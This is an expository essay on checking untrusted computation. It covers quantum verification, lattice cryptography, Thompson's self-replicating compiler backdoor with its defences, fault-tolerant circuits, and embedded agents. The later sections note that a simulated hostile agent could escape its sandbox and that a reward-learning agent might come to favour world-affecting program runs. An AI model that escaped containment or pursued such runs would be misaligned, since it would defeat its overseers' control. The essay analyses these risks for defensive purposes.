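3. The checker flips a coin. On heads, it asks for a standard measurement of everything and tests whether the reported bit and input really lead to y.
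4. On tails, it asks for a Hadamard measurement of everything. The worker returns a bit b and a string d, which the checker decodes.

The checker can decode them because it made the functions and kept a *trapdoor*, secret information that lets it work backwards from y. Suppose x₀ is 0110 and x₁ is 1100, so they differ in the first and third places. If d is 1001, it has a 1 in just one of those places. The checker flips b because that number is odd, and would leave b alone if it were even. For a qubit that needed a standard measurement, the checker ignores b and d and reads the result from y.

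The worker could measure y's input and learn x₀ or x₁, but it can't find both. It also can't predict whether the checker will flip b, so it can't choose how tampering with its answer changes the recorded result. Mahadev proved that if a worker always passes the test in step 3, no efficient quantum computer can distinguish the checker's results from honest measurements of some real state. If the claim is false, that state violates the constraints, and the checker detects the violation.

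A worker might prepare for only one outcome of the coin flip. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* (2019) bounds its chance of passing one run with a false claim at 3/4. The chance of passing all of fifty independent runs is less than one in a million. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (2019) removes the need for back-and-forth messages after an initial setup.

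Mahadev's method needs resources that grow with g³, where g is the number of gates, or 10^18 for a million gates before counting the cryptography. Holler and Natarajan reduced the growth to g times some power of its logarithm. They have one machine play both sides of games like CHSH, with the first question encrypted so that the machine can compute an answer without reading it. The encryption replaces the physical separation between two machines. Their theorem describes only the growth, and the cryptographic factor it leaves out may still be very large.

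### The lattice problem behind it

Both protocols rely on *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from equations that contain small random errors. Suppose the secrets are s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 7, and arithmetic wraps around at 101. The correct equation might be 5s₁ + 8s₂ = 71, but the problem gives 72 as the result. Without the errors, anyone could find the secrets with school algebra. With hundreds of unknowns, combining the equations also combines the errors, until they are too large for this method to recover the secrets.

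*Beyond LWE* (2026) explains the main reason for confidence that LWE is hard. Oded Regev proved that a fast algorithm for LWE would give a fast quantum algorithm for finding short vectors approximately in *any* lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. LWE is therefore at least as hard as the worst cases of this much-studied problem, but nobody has proved that those cases are hard.

A quantum attack on LWE would matter immediately here, because the party being checked already has a large quantum computer. Most other users of lattice cryptography would be safe until somebody built one.

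In November 2026, Anthropic published such an attack on structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow shorter keys. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which is far below exponential for very large problems. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, two structured versions of LWE, can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers, but that generic LWE, which Mahadev's construction uses, apparently remains hard.

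The attack isn't practical even on structured lattices of the sizes in use. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers estimates that the attack would need well over 2^1000 quantum operations for the smallest parameters in the NIST standards. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the speed-up appears only when the structured blocks are much larger than those in the standards.

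Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers this and new theoretical results meaningful evidence for their security. Designers who want to make Mahadev's protocol more efficient now have a good reason not to switch to structured lattices.

Generic LWE has had two false alarms. In 2024 a paper described a fast quantum attack, and two researchers independently found the mistake eight days later (Schneier, 2024, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*). In August 2026 a preprint claimed to solve the dihedral coset problem, which would also have threatened lattice-based cryptography. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, by fprox, links to a refutation.

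### Cross-entropy benchmarking

Today's machines are too noisy for Mahadev's protocol, so experimenters have mostly used a statistical score. In *cross-entropy benchmarking*, or XEB, the quantum computer runs a random circuit on n qubits and returns samples. An ordinary computer calculates the ideal probability p of each returned string, and the score is

XEB = 2^n × (average of p) − 1.

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give its four outputs with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. An honest, noiseless machine returns the outputs at those rates, so the average probability of the outputs it returns is 0.365. The score is four times that average minus 1, or 0.46. Random guessing scores 0. For large random circuits, a perfect machine scores about 1, and noise moves the score towards 0.

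In this example, a machine that always returned the first output would score 1, more than twice the honest score, without sampling correctly. A checker would notice the repetition, but subtler cheats can also score well. Soundness depends on the conjecture that no classical computer can quickly produce high-scoring outputs, and Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that related conjectures fail for shallow circuits. The check also needs the ideal probabilities, which nobody can compute for the hardest circuits, so experimenters extrapolate from easier ones.

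In 2019 a 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to produce samples that, by an estimate made at the time, would have taken a classical supercomputer 10,000 years. That estimate assumed one classical algorithm. Qiu and colleagues recount that better algorithms cut the time to days, then hours, then minutes, and finally produced better samples in less time than the experiment took.

### Certified randomness

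Cross-entropy benchmarking (XEB) is more useful when the quantum computer must answer by a deadline. Someone who buys random bits can't tell by looking at them whether the seller generated them today or stored a copy last year. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025) sent fresh random circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit Quantinuum machine, which replied in 2.154 seconds on average, just within the 2.2-second limit. Frontier, then the world's fastest supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate each circuit.

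In that time, Frontier could complete only about 2 percent of a simulation, which would give a score of about 0.02. The researchers collected 30,010 samples, checked 1,522 and measured a score of 0.32, above their threshold of 0.3. Checking those 1,522 would take about a day and a half at the combined speed of the supercomputers they used, while the quantum computer had spent 18 hours on all 30,010.

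Liu and colleagues used the score and the response time to certify 71,313 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, out of about 1.7 million raw bits. The total is low because they assumed that a cheater would have a perfect quantum computer and classical machines four times as powerful as Frontier. Such a cheater could simulate most of the replies, but at least 1,297 would have to come from the quantum computer. They could not have certified any entropy at the same one-in-a-million security level if they had assumed classical machines six times as powerful as Frontier.

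The guarantee covers only a cheating server that either samples honestly from a quantum computer or simulates circuits with the best methods known to the client. A new, faster method for approximate simulation could weaken the guarantee.

### Checking quality without simulation

Researchers at IBM and the University of Chicago tried to check hard circuits without simulating them. They started with *Clifford* circuits, which ordinary computers can simulate easily, and added extra qubits to detect errors. They kept only the runs with no detected errors and measured their *fidelity*, which is how close they came to the ideal state, with 1 being perfect. They then inserted *T gates*, which make a circuit hard to simulate, in places where they wouldn't disturb the error detection. The fidelity measured on the easy circuit is therefore a lower bound for the hard one. For a circuit with 64 qubits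 and 314 T gates, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) gives a lower bound of 0.349.

This bound is useful to experimenters measuring noise in their own machine, but less useful to a customer who distrusts the worker, because the worker can see which circuit contains the T gates and behave differently on it.

In July 2026 IBM announced that the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era". By November, Qiu and colleagues had reproduced two of the experiments on eight GPUs:

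| Circuit | Quantum fidelity | Classical fidelity | Quantum time | Classical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates, special final measurement | 0.37 | exact | 1,950 s | 1,265 s |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | at least 0.349 | at least 0.908 | 870 s | 864 s |

They traced the second circuit's weakness to its checks. T gates can go only where the checks can't detect them, and good checks leave few such places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers, and late T gates make a circuit only slightly harder to simulate. Qiu and colleagues found that better checks don't always make a circuit easier to simulate, so a different design might avoid the problem.

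InternetUA's *Важливий рубіж. Квантовий комп’ютер розгромив класичний у математичній грі* (2026) describes another approach, taken by Quantinuum. The test secretly divides all possible strings into two equal groups, A and B. A classical player sees one string from A and must name one from B, while the quantum player gets a superposition of all the strings in A. Quantinuum's H2 machine, using up to 55 qubits, beat a limit that mathematicians have proved for every classical player. The test needs no conjecture about hard problems, but the players receive different inputs, and the game doesn't check any program a customer might want to run.

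A second quantum computer could also check the first. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* gives Google's 2025 experiment as an example, although Google didn't use a second machine to check it. Google's processor ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards and measured how far the disturbance had spread. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need about 13,000 times as long to calculate the result. Because the output is an average, not a random string, another quantum computer of similar quality should get the same number to within its noise. This comparison needs no cryptographic assumption, but it can't expose an error that both machines share.

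## Who checks the checker?

Every check so far assumes that the checker works. If the biologist's laptop accepts a proof, the verdict is only as reliable as the laptop's trusted base, which includes the compiler that turned the checking program into machine instructions. A second computer could check the laptop, but a third would then have to check the second computer's trusted base.

### Thompson's compiler

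People look for malicious code in a program's *source code*, the text that programmers write. A compiler translates this into an *executable*, the instructions that the processor runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed that an executable can contain a flaw that appears in no source code at all. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built the attack from these parts:

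1. A program can print its own source code. It stores its text as data and prints that data twice, once as code and once as the stored copy. It can copy any other code along with itself in the same way.
2. A compiler's executable can contain information that its source code lacks. The C compiler is itself a C program. To make it accept \v as the symbol for a vertical tab, Thompson first had to write the tab's number, 11, in the compiler's source. After compiling that version once, Thompson could replace the 11 with \v. The number now existed only in the executable, which passed it on whenever it compiled the compiler again.
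3. Thompson added two rules to the compiler. When it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted a secret password. When it compiled the compiler, it inserted both rules. Thompson compiled this version once, then deleted the rules from the source.

From then on, clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program. Inspecting the source and recompiling everything didn't help, because the compromised compiler did the recompiling. A compiler could alter the biologist's checking program in the same way to accept every proof from a particular worker.

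Thompson got the idea for the attack from a 1974 US Air Force review of an earlier operating system, and he actually carried it out. research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reproduces the original code, which is only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Thompson arranged for another group at Bell Labs to copy the compiler. The group became suspicious because a bug in the attack, which a more careful attacker would have avoided, made the executable grow by a byte each time it compiled itself.

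The same trick works with any program that handles other programs. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026), Malka, Sharma and colleagues altered one copy of strip, a tool that removes unneeded information from finished executables. That copy was among the ready-made programs from which NixOS, a version of Linux, builds everything else. The change, which a check of the compiler alone would have missed, spread to each new copy of strip and from there to almost every executable in a graphical installer.

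### Diverse double-compiling

In 1998 Henry Spencer suggested using a second compiler to expose this kind of flaw. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out the method and proved that it works under stated assumptions. Let A be the executable of the suspect compiler, S its source code, and T a different compiler. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the test goes like this:

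1. Compile S with A. The result should be A again, bit for bit. If it isn't, some setting or file is missing and the test can't continue. A compromised compiler can pass this step.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result X. X will look quite different from A, because T translates programs in its own way. But if both are correct translations of S, they behave alike.
3. Compile S with X, and call the result Y.
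4. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If A is faithful to its source, A and X are two translations of the same compiler. Given the same input, S, they must produce the same output, so Y equals A. If A contains a self-copying flaw, the flaw cannot get into Y, because A was not used to make X or Y, and so Y and A will not match.

The compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input. Many builds don't, because they include the time, the user's name or the name of a folder in their output. Thompson's lecture eventually led programmers to remove such differences, according to *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025). Bitcoin's main software became reproducible in 2011 so users could confirm that nobody had altered the executable to steal their money.

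The test also requires T to be "trusted", which Wheeler uses in a narrow sense to mean that there is good reason to believe T contains nothing that would change the result when it compiles S. T can be slow, have bugs that don't affect S, or even sabotage other programs. But if T contains the same flaw as A, Y will match A and the test will pass.

Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs share mistakes, so an ordinary bug common to both compilers could escape the test. But Wheeler argues that two teams are extremely unlikely to write the same self-copying attack by accident. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers on purpose, and the defender can choose T after the attack. The defender can also repeat the test with several compilers, or write a small one and keep it secret.

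Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, one of the most widely used. Another was a small compiler with a known self-copying flaw, which the method exposed.

Passing the test means only that the executable matches the source code, so somebody still has to read the source. In 2016 users found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding code for collecting usage data to the programs it compiled. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* gives this as an example of something the test would not normally detect.

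The computer that runs the test can also be compromised. It could replace Y with a copy of A just before the comparison, or run a corrupted compiler but return a clean one when the file is read. Wheeler suggests reading the disk from another machine, or extending the test to the operating system. Extending it to chips is much harder, because nobody has an easy way to confirm that two chips are identical.

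### Starting from 357 bytes

Another approach is to start with a program small enough for a person to check without a compiler. In 2023 Guix, a project that distributes free software, announced that it could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a program of 357 bytes. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes this program, called hex0, which turns pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and skips comments. For example, the digits 58 in its source become one byte with that value.

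The source of hex0 is a list of the program's bytes with explanations beside them, so a patient reader can compare it with the executable by eye. The Guix project argues that this makes it reasonable to count the executable as source code. The build then uses hex0 to make a slightly more capable tool, which makes a better one, and so on until there is a simple C compiler. That compiler is used to build larger ones and eventually GCC.

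The trusted base includes more than the 357 bytes of hex0. When Guix made its announcement, the build still needed a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes to direct it, and it ran on an ordinary Linux kernel. live-bootstrap, a project with a similar aim, describes starting without first preparing anything on another computer as an unsolved problem. Even if hex0 has no flaws, the processor must run it correctly.

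### Von Neumann's unreliable parts

Processors contain parts that sometimes fail, and so does any circuit added to check them. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) treated error as "an essential part of the process" and asked whether a machine could compute reliably when every component can fail at random, as animal brains seemed to do.

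The construction uses a three-input gate that outputs the majority value. Its inputs come from three copies of a circuit, each wrong with probability η. If the copies fail independently, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, the same formula as for a vote among three workers. But here the gate that takes the vote is also unreliable, and flips its output with probability ε.

The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. Writing θ for 3η² − 2η³, the new error rate is

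θ(1 − ε) + (1 − θ)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Take gates that fail 1 percent of the time and a circuit that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Here θ is 0.028, so the new error rate is 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.028, or about 0.037. Three copies of this larger circuit can feed another majority gate, and so on:

| Rounds of voting | Copies of the original circuit | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
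| 1 | 3 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.011 |

After that, the rate settles near 0.0103. It can never fall below ε, which is 0.01 here, because the last gate can fail even when all its inputs are right.

Voting stops helping if the gates are too unreliable. The error rate settles where the formula gives back the same η. One such value is always 1/2, at which the output is no better than a coin toss. Any others must satisfy

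(1 − 2ε)η² − (1 − 2ε)η + ε = 0.

Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, shows that this equation has a solution below 1/2 only if ε is less than 1/6. With ε = 0.2, an initial error rate of 0.1 rises to 0.217, then 0.272, then 0.309, and continues towards 1/2.

The exact limit depends on the gates. Sun extends the calculation to majority gates with more inputs, and the limit rises to about 0.23 for five inputs. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) puts the limit for two-input gates at (3 − √7)/4, or about 0.089, in circuits where each gate feeds only one other.

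Tripling the whole circuit at every round soon becomes impractical. Von Neumann also described *multiplexing*, in which a bundle of wires carries each bit and extra gates restore agreement within the bundle after every operation, so errors don't build up over a long computation. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes the number of extra gates as modest when the failure rate is below the threshold. But the last gate, which turns the final bundle into a single bit, can still fail.

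### Gács's cellular automata

A von Neumann circuit performs one fixed calculation. A general computer also has to store data, perhaps for years, in memory that is subject to faults. Gács (1986) points out that stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it, so a reliable computer made entirely of unreliable parts must repair itself everywhere at once. A conventional processor works on only a little of its memory at a time while errors collect in the rest. In *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, Gács (1989) notes that designs that work on one place at a time therefore have to exempt some part from faults.

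Gács studied *cellular automata*, arrays of identical cells that all update at the same time. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its neighbours. A simple rule by Andrei Toom can preserve one bit in a two-dimensional array. Every cell holds a copy of the bit and updates it to the majority value among its own copy and those of its northern and eastern neighbours.

Suppose a fault has put the wrong value into a three-by-three square of cells. The cell in the square's north-east corner has two correct neighbours, which outvote it. Once it is corrected, the wrong cells next to it are outvoted in the same way, and the whole square disappears in five steps if no new faults occur. In 1988 Gács and John Reif used Toom's rule to build a reliable computer in three dimensions. They spread a copy of each cell of a one-dimensional computer across a whole plane, and the rule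 repairs the plane.

A single row of cells has no such corners. A long run of wrong cells touches the correct ones only at its two ends, and the states of the cells there don't show which side is wrong. Researchers therefore conjectured that every noisy one-dimensional automaton eventually loses all information about its initial state. Gács disproved this. In his construction, which he explains in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023), the row simulates a similar but more reliable automaton, which simulates a still more reliable one, and so on without end.

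Groups of cells, called colonies, each simulate one larger cell and store its information with enough redundancy to repair an isolated fault. As a rough illustration, suppose that a colony has 100 cells, takes 1,000 steps to simulate one step, and fails only if two faults occur in that time. This gives 100,000 chances for a fault, and fewer than 10^10 pairs of chances. If each cell fails with probability 10^−12 per step, a colony fails with probability below 10^−14, a colony of colonies below 10^−18, and the next level below 10^−26. With a starting rate of 10^−9, the bound would instead rise at each level.

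Gács's theorem requires the fault rate to be below some small threshold, although *Simulation of Gacs' Automaton* (2024) describes the design as stable against any amount of noise. Faults in different places and at different times must also be close to independent. A fault may change a cell's state, but the cell must then resume following the rule. A finite row has room for only a limited number of levels, so it will eventually fail.

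The design needs an enormous amount of hardware and time. In the illustration, a cell three levels up occupies a million real cells and takes a billion real steps for each of its own. The design is also extremely complicated. The full proof, published in 2001, fills more than 200 pages, and Gács says that nobody has yet found a simpler example. No one would build a computer this way, but the result means that reliable computing doesn't require even one perfect component.

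### When the faults are deliberate

Von Neumann's and Gács's results do not hold against an attacker, because both depend on faults rarely coinciding. If parts fail independently with probability 0.01, ten particular parts all fail together with probability 10^−20, but an attacker who controls those ten parts can make them fail together every time. An attacker can corrupt the output of von Neumann's circuit by controlling only the last gate.

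Suppose the attacker controls every part of the biologist's laptop, and the laptop tests itself. An honest laptop that passes the test ends up in some physical state, with values in its memory, a record of its coin flips, and the word "accept" on the screen. The attacker can put a compromised laptop into the same state without running the test, so any verdict that depends only on the laptop's state will be the same for both. A self-test that accepts honest machines therefore has no soundness against this attacker.

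Random questions don't help if the attacker controls the random choices and can pick questions that the wrong answer passes, such as the column (1, 0) in the earlier example of Freivalds's check. Rolling dice by hand wouldn't solve the problem, since the laptop could ignore the numbers the biologist typed in, or run the check properly and change "reject" to "accept" at the end.

Real attackers rarely have this much control. They have to prepare for tests they haven't seen, and their own code has bugs, as Thompson's did. A defender can exploit this by making the trusted base smaller or more varied.

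A smaller trusted base has fewer places where a flaw could go unnoticed, and people can examine all of it. A person can read 357 bytes in an afternoon, but not 25 megabytes. Using a simple trusted chip to check a fast untrusted one has the same advantage. But if the small trusted part is compromised, the check provides no assurance.

Using different tools forces an attacker to compromise several of them in the same way. If each of three independent compilers has a 1 percent chance of containing a particular attack, the chance that all three contain it is one in a million. But if all three run on the same model of processor, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that somebody has tampered with its design to spoil the comparison, the overall risk is at least one in a thousand. Using a different processor could then reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth compiler, which would have almost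 no effect.

The biologist could run the checking program on the laptop and on an old computer with a different make of processor, using a different compiler for each. If the verdicts differ, at least one of the machines is wrong. The biologist should read both screens in person, because a compromised laptop could falsely report that the two verdicts agree.

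## How should an agent treat a computer that is part of its own environment?

The biologist can compare the outputs of two computers because the biologist's own memory and judgement don't run on either of them. An artificial agent may lack this advantage, because its memory, its random numbers and the program that chooses its actions all depend on physical hardware that the device it wants to check may be able to access. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals, have asked what such an agent can still learn and trust.

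### Agents outside and inside the world

In the standard model, an agent and its environment affect each other only by exchanging messages. At each step the agent sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. The best-known ideal agent of this kind is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. It discards programs whose output doesn't match what it has observed, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. No computer could run AIXI, although a computer could run any of the environments it considers.

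Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic and compare them to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and touches only the controller. An *embedded* agent is part of the world it acts on. It therefore

- has no well-defined input and output channels;
- is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of it;
- can reason about itself and improve itself;
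- consists of the same kinds of parts as everything else.

Unlike a dualistic agent consulting an outside computer, an embedded agent can't assume that the computer affects it only through the answer. The computer may also affect the agent's memory or the circuits that do its checking.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent's memory

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring studied an agent whose program is safe but whose memory the environment supplies anew at every step. The memory should hold the history of the agent's actions and observations. They call a history true if its only changes have been the addition of one action and one observation at each step, and counterfeit otherwise.

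An agent can detect some counterfeit histories. If it is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action after the same history, it can run its own program on the observations it remembers. A remembered action that the program would not have taken proves that the history is counterfeit.

An environment can avoid detection by choosing carefully which of the agent's memories to change. Suppose it repeatedly lets ten steps pass, erases the last five, and changes the latest remaining observation. Every remembered action is still the one the program would have chosen, so the agent notices nothing while losing half of its past. Orseau and Ring proved that the number of undetected changes can keep growing in proportion to the time elapsed.

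A trustworthy clock would reveal that steps are missing, but the environment could fill the gap with invented steps. Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that whether this works depends on the agent's goal. In some environments, agents that seek rewards or accurate predictions become predictable, so the environment can invent consistent histories for them indefinitely. An agent that seeks knowledge stays unpredictable, so an environment could deceive it only a limited number of times, although the agent might still fail to detect some systematic rewriting of its whole history. Encrypting the memory could help only in environments that let the agent write to it.

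One theorem shows that acting at random can be better than following any fixed rule. Suppose an agent has two possible actions, and the environment resets the agent's memory to the same state before each choice. After the agent's first choice, the environment rewards only the other action. A deterministic agent repeats its first choice every time and never earns a reward, while an agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns one about half the time.

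An agent that knows its memory may be false has to ask which environments would have produced what it remembers. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring give a memory m the probability

P(m) = Σ w_q × (sum of γ_t over the times t at which q produces m) / Γ.

The outer sum runs over all environments q, each with a weight w_q that is larger for simpler environments. The numbers γ_t are larger for earlier times, and Γ is their total. If each step counts half as much as the one before, an environment that always produces m contributes its full weight, while one that runs through every possible memory once and reaches m at step 20 contributes about a millionth of its weight. On this view, an agent that finds the word "accept" in its memory has to compare the probability that an honest check put it there with the probability that something else did. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be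 no canonical way to assign these probabilities.

### When the environment runs the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, a companion paper by Orseau and Ring, moves the agent into its environment in two stages. In the first, the environment stores the agent's program and memory, while an outside machine of unlimited speed does the agent's computing. At each step, the agent proposes its next version, and the environment determines what that version will be. No reward-seeking agent can then do as well as every other agent in all environments, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its code, gives it no reward and gives every other agent the maximum reward.

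In the second stage, the environment also runs the agent. What happens to the agent's part of the world is now just more physics, so separate actions and observations drop out of the formula:

V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) × [γ_t × u(h, s) + V(h, s)].

Here h is the history so far, s is a possible next state of the agent's part of the world, and ρ(s | h) is the probability that the environment produces s. The function u scores the history, and γ_t weights the score by time. V(h) is the average score to come. The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those up to a fixed length.

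Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The agent starts as a square of cells and scores a point for every step that a certain pattern inside it, called the "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one that avoids them for longest on average.

An embedded agent's computations affect its environment, so when it predicts the consequences of its actions, it has to include the effects of making the prediction. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by ranking the possible programs from outside the environment. In their model, only the programmers who write the first version make a real choice. Their formula therefore defines a best agent but doesn't give a running agent a procedure for deciding whether to trust a particular device.

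### What counts as running a program?

To judge whether a device ran a program correctly, an agent needs to know what it means for a physical object to run a program. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, constructs a mapping from a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 to an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Signals from outside keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s₁ to s₇ be its ranges of states in the seven successive minutes. If A is defined as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

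John Searle argued similarly that any complex enough object runs any program under some description, as *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) recounts. His example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses this argument to conclude that computation depends on an observer's description and so can't be what makes a system conscious.

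Chalmers replied that Putnam's labels describe only what happened on one occasion. An object runs a program only if it *would* have moved to the right next state from any of the program's states. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of a physical process that matches 3 × 3 = 9 once. The process is a multiplier only if it would also have given the right answers to other multiplication questions. The rock fails this test because a slightly warmer day could have put it in a state that has no label.

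Chalmers then found that this requirement is too easy to meet. A rock that contains a clock and a dial meets it for every automaton without inputs. For automata with inputs, any device that gives the right outputs meets it if the device also has a dial and records its inputs. Suppose one program always outputs 0, while another tests whether each input is prime and then outputs 0 regardless of the result. A device that runs the first program, has a dial and records its inputs also counts as running the second.

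To exclude such cases, Chalmers divided a program's state into parts and required each part to correspond to a separate region of the device, with the regions affecting one another as the program specifies. A device could meet this condition by trickery only if every region recorded the state of all the others. With three regions, the records would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times their original size, which no real device could store. Chalmers concedes that the condition may be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around as memory becomes free.

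Philosophers haven't settled what makes a physical system count as performing a computation. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, retreats to the weaker claim that every open system reproduces the sequence of states in one particular run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a newer result that may defeat even causal and counterfactual requirements. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose instead that the physical states must carry as much information about the course of the computation as the program's own states do. Kersten (2026) reports in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation* that they use this condition to reject an automaton construction inspired by Chalmers's.

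Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the most useful reply, for an agent that wants answers, to the claim that a waterfall plays chess. To use the waterfall, a player would have to encode a position as a state of the water and decode a later state as a move. Aaronson conjectures that any program that chooses good moves with the waterfall's help could choose equally good ones without it, in similar time and memory. If he is right, the encoding and decoding do all the computation needed to choose the moves.

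Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they ask which of the problems computers can solve quickly are the hardest. They compare two problems by translating one into the other. If the translator were powerful enough to solve the first problem, every problem would count as equally hard, so they restrict it to very little memory. Aaronson concludes that a claim of equivalence between two computations is meaningful only if the translation is too weak to perform either of them.

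The same rule excludes Putnam's rock as a calculator. Somebody could label the rock's final state "8,051" and say that it had multiplied 83 by 97, but they would have to do the multiplication themselves to know which label to use. An agent can protect itself by deciding, before the device starts, how it will read the answer. This supports only the claim that the answer is right, because two devices can give identical answers while arguably running different programs, as the prime test example shows.

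### A core and an envelope

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in agent foundations, includes the outside computer in the definition of the agent. Kosoy's *metacognitive agents*, formerly called Turing reinforcement learning, consist of a *core*, which is the agent's own learning algorithm, and an *envelope*, which is a separate computer on which the core can run any program. The core learns about computations by watching what programs output, much as it learns about the weather by watching the sky.

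Suppose a short program predicts floods correctly but takes a week to run, so every forecast arrives too late. Because the program is short, the core can learn that it is right from relatively few floods. A much longer program gives the same forecasts in a minute, but learning it directly from floods would take far more observations. In its spare time, the core can run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. It can then use the fast one without seeing any more floods.

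Experiments in the outside world are riskier than running programs because of *traps*, actions whose consequences nobody can undo. If one of two doors leads over a cliff and an agent can't tell which, it can't safely find out by trying them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy therefore proposes treating most program runs as free of irreversible harm. Under this assumption, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by experiment and use them to plan its actions in the world.

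Kosoy measures success by *regret*, the difference between the reward an agent gets and the reward the best policy would have brought. Kosoy's standard for the best policy lies between two others. Comparing the agent with one that already knows every program's output would usually set an impossible standard. Ignoring the envelope would set the standard too low, because the agent could meet it without using what it can learn from programs.

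Kosoy acknowledges exceptions to the assumption that running a program is harmless. A program might exploit a flaw in the hardware, as a Rowhammer attack does. An agent that is certain its computations have no side effects might also simulate a hostile agent, which could then escape. Kosoy suggests making small random changes to the code on each run, so that exploits that need an exact sequence of instructions will rarely work.

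Even if most runs are harmless, an agent that makes enough of them can still cause harm. If each run does irreversible harm with probability 10^−9, an agent that makes a billion runs has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding harm. If random variation stopped 999 exploits in 1,000, the agent could make a trillion runs at the same total risk. These calculations assume that the agent doesn't favour dangerous programs, but an agent that learns which runs are followed by rewards might come to prefer those that affect the world directly.

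### Simulator, Learner and Controller

Kosoy has also outlined a version of this design for *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across that set.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains the theory's criterion for whether the universe runs a program. The universe runs the program if the physical world would look different depending on whether the program's output was 0 or 1. If the world would look the same, there is no reason to think the universe runs it, and if the two cases partly overlap, the probability is in between. By this criterion a rock presumably doesn't play chess, since it would look the same whatever move a chess program chose. The agent finds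 its place in the world by applying the criterion to its own source code.

The design has three modules:

- the *Simulator*, a general-purpose computer that runs programs as experiments;
- the *Learner*, which chooses the experiments, sees the results and finally writes a program;
- the *Controller*, another general-purpose computer, which runs that program and deals with the outside world.

The Learner works with the Simulator during a training phase before the Controller takes over. Roughly, Kosoy's learning criterion requires the Learner's average loss to approach that of the best possible policy as training gets longer. Loss is a penalty between 0 and 1 for how badly things turn out.

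A Learner can't learn anything about mathematics from a Simulator that returns made-up results. But a large enough world may contain many copies of the same Learner, some of them attached to fake Simulators. Kosoy's criterion therefore counts only the copies connected to a genuine Simulator. It evaluates what would happen if the Learner followed another policy by changing the behaviour of all three modules together, not just the Learner's. This also excludes the side effects of the Simulator's runs.

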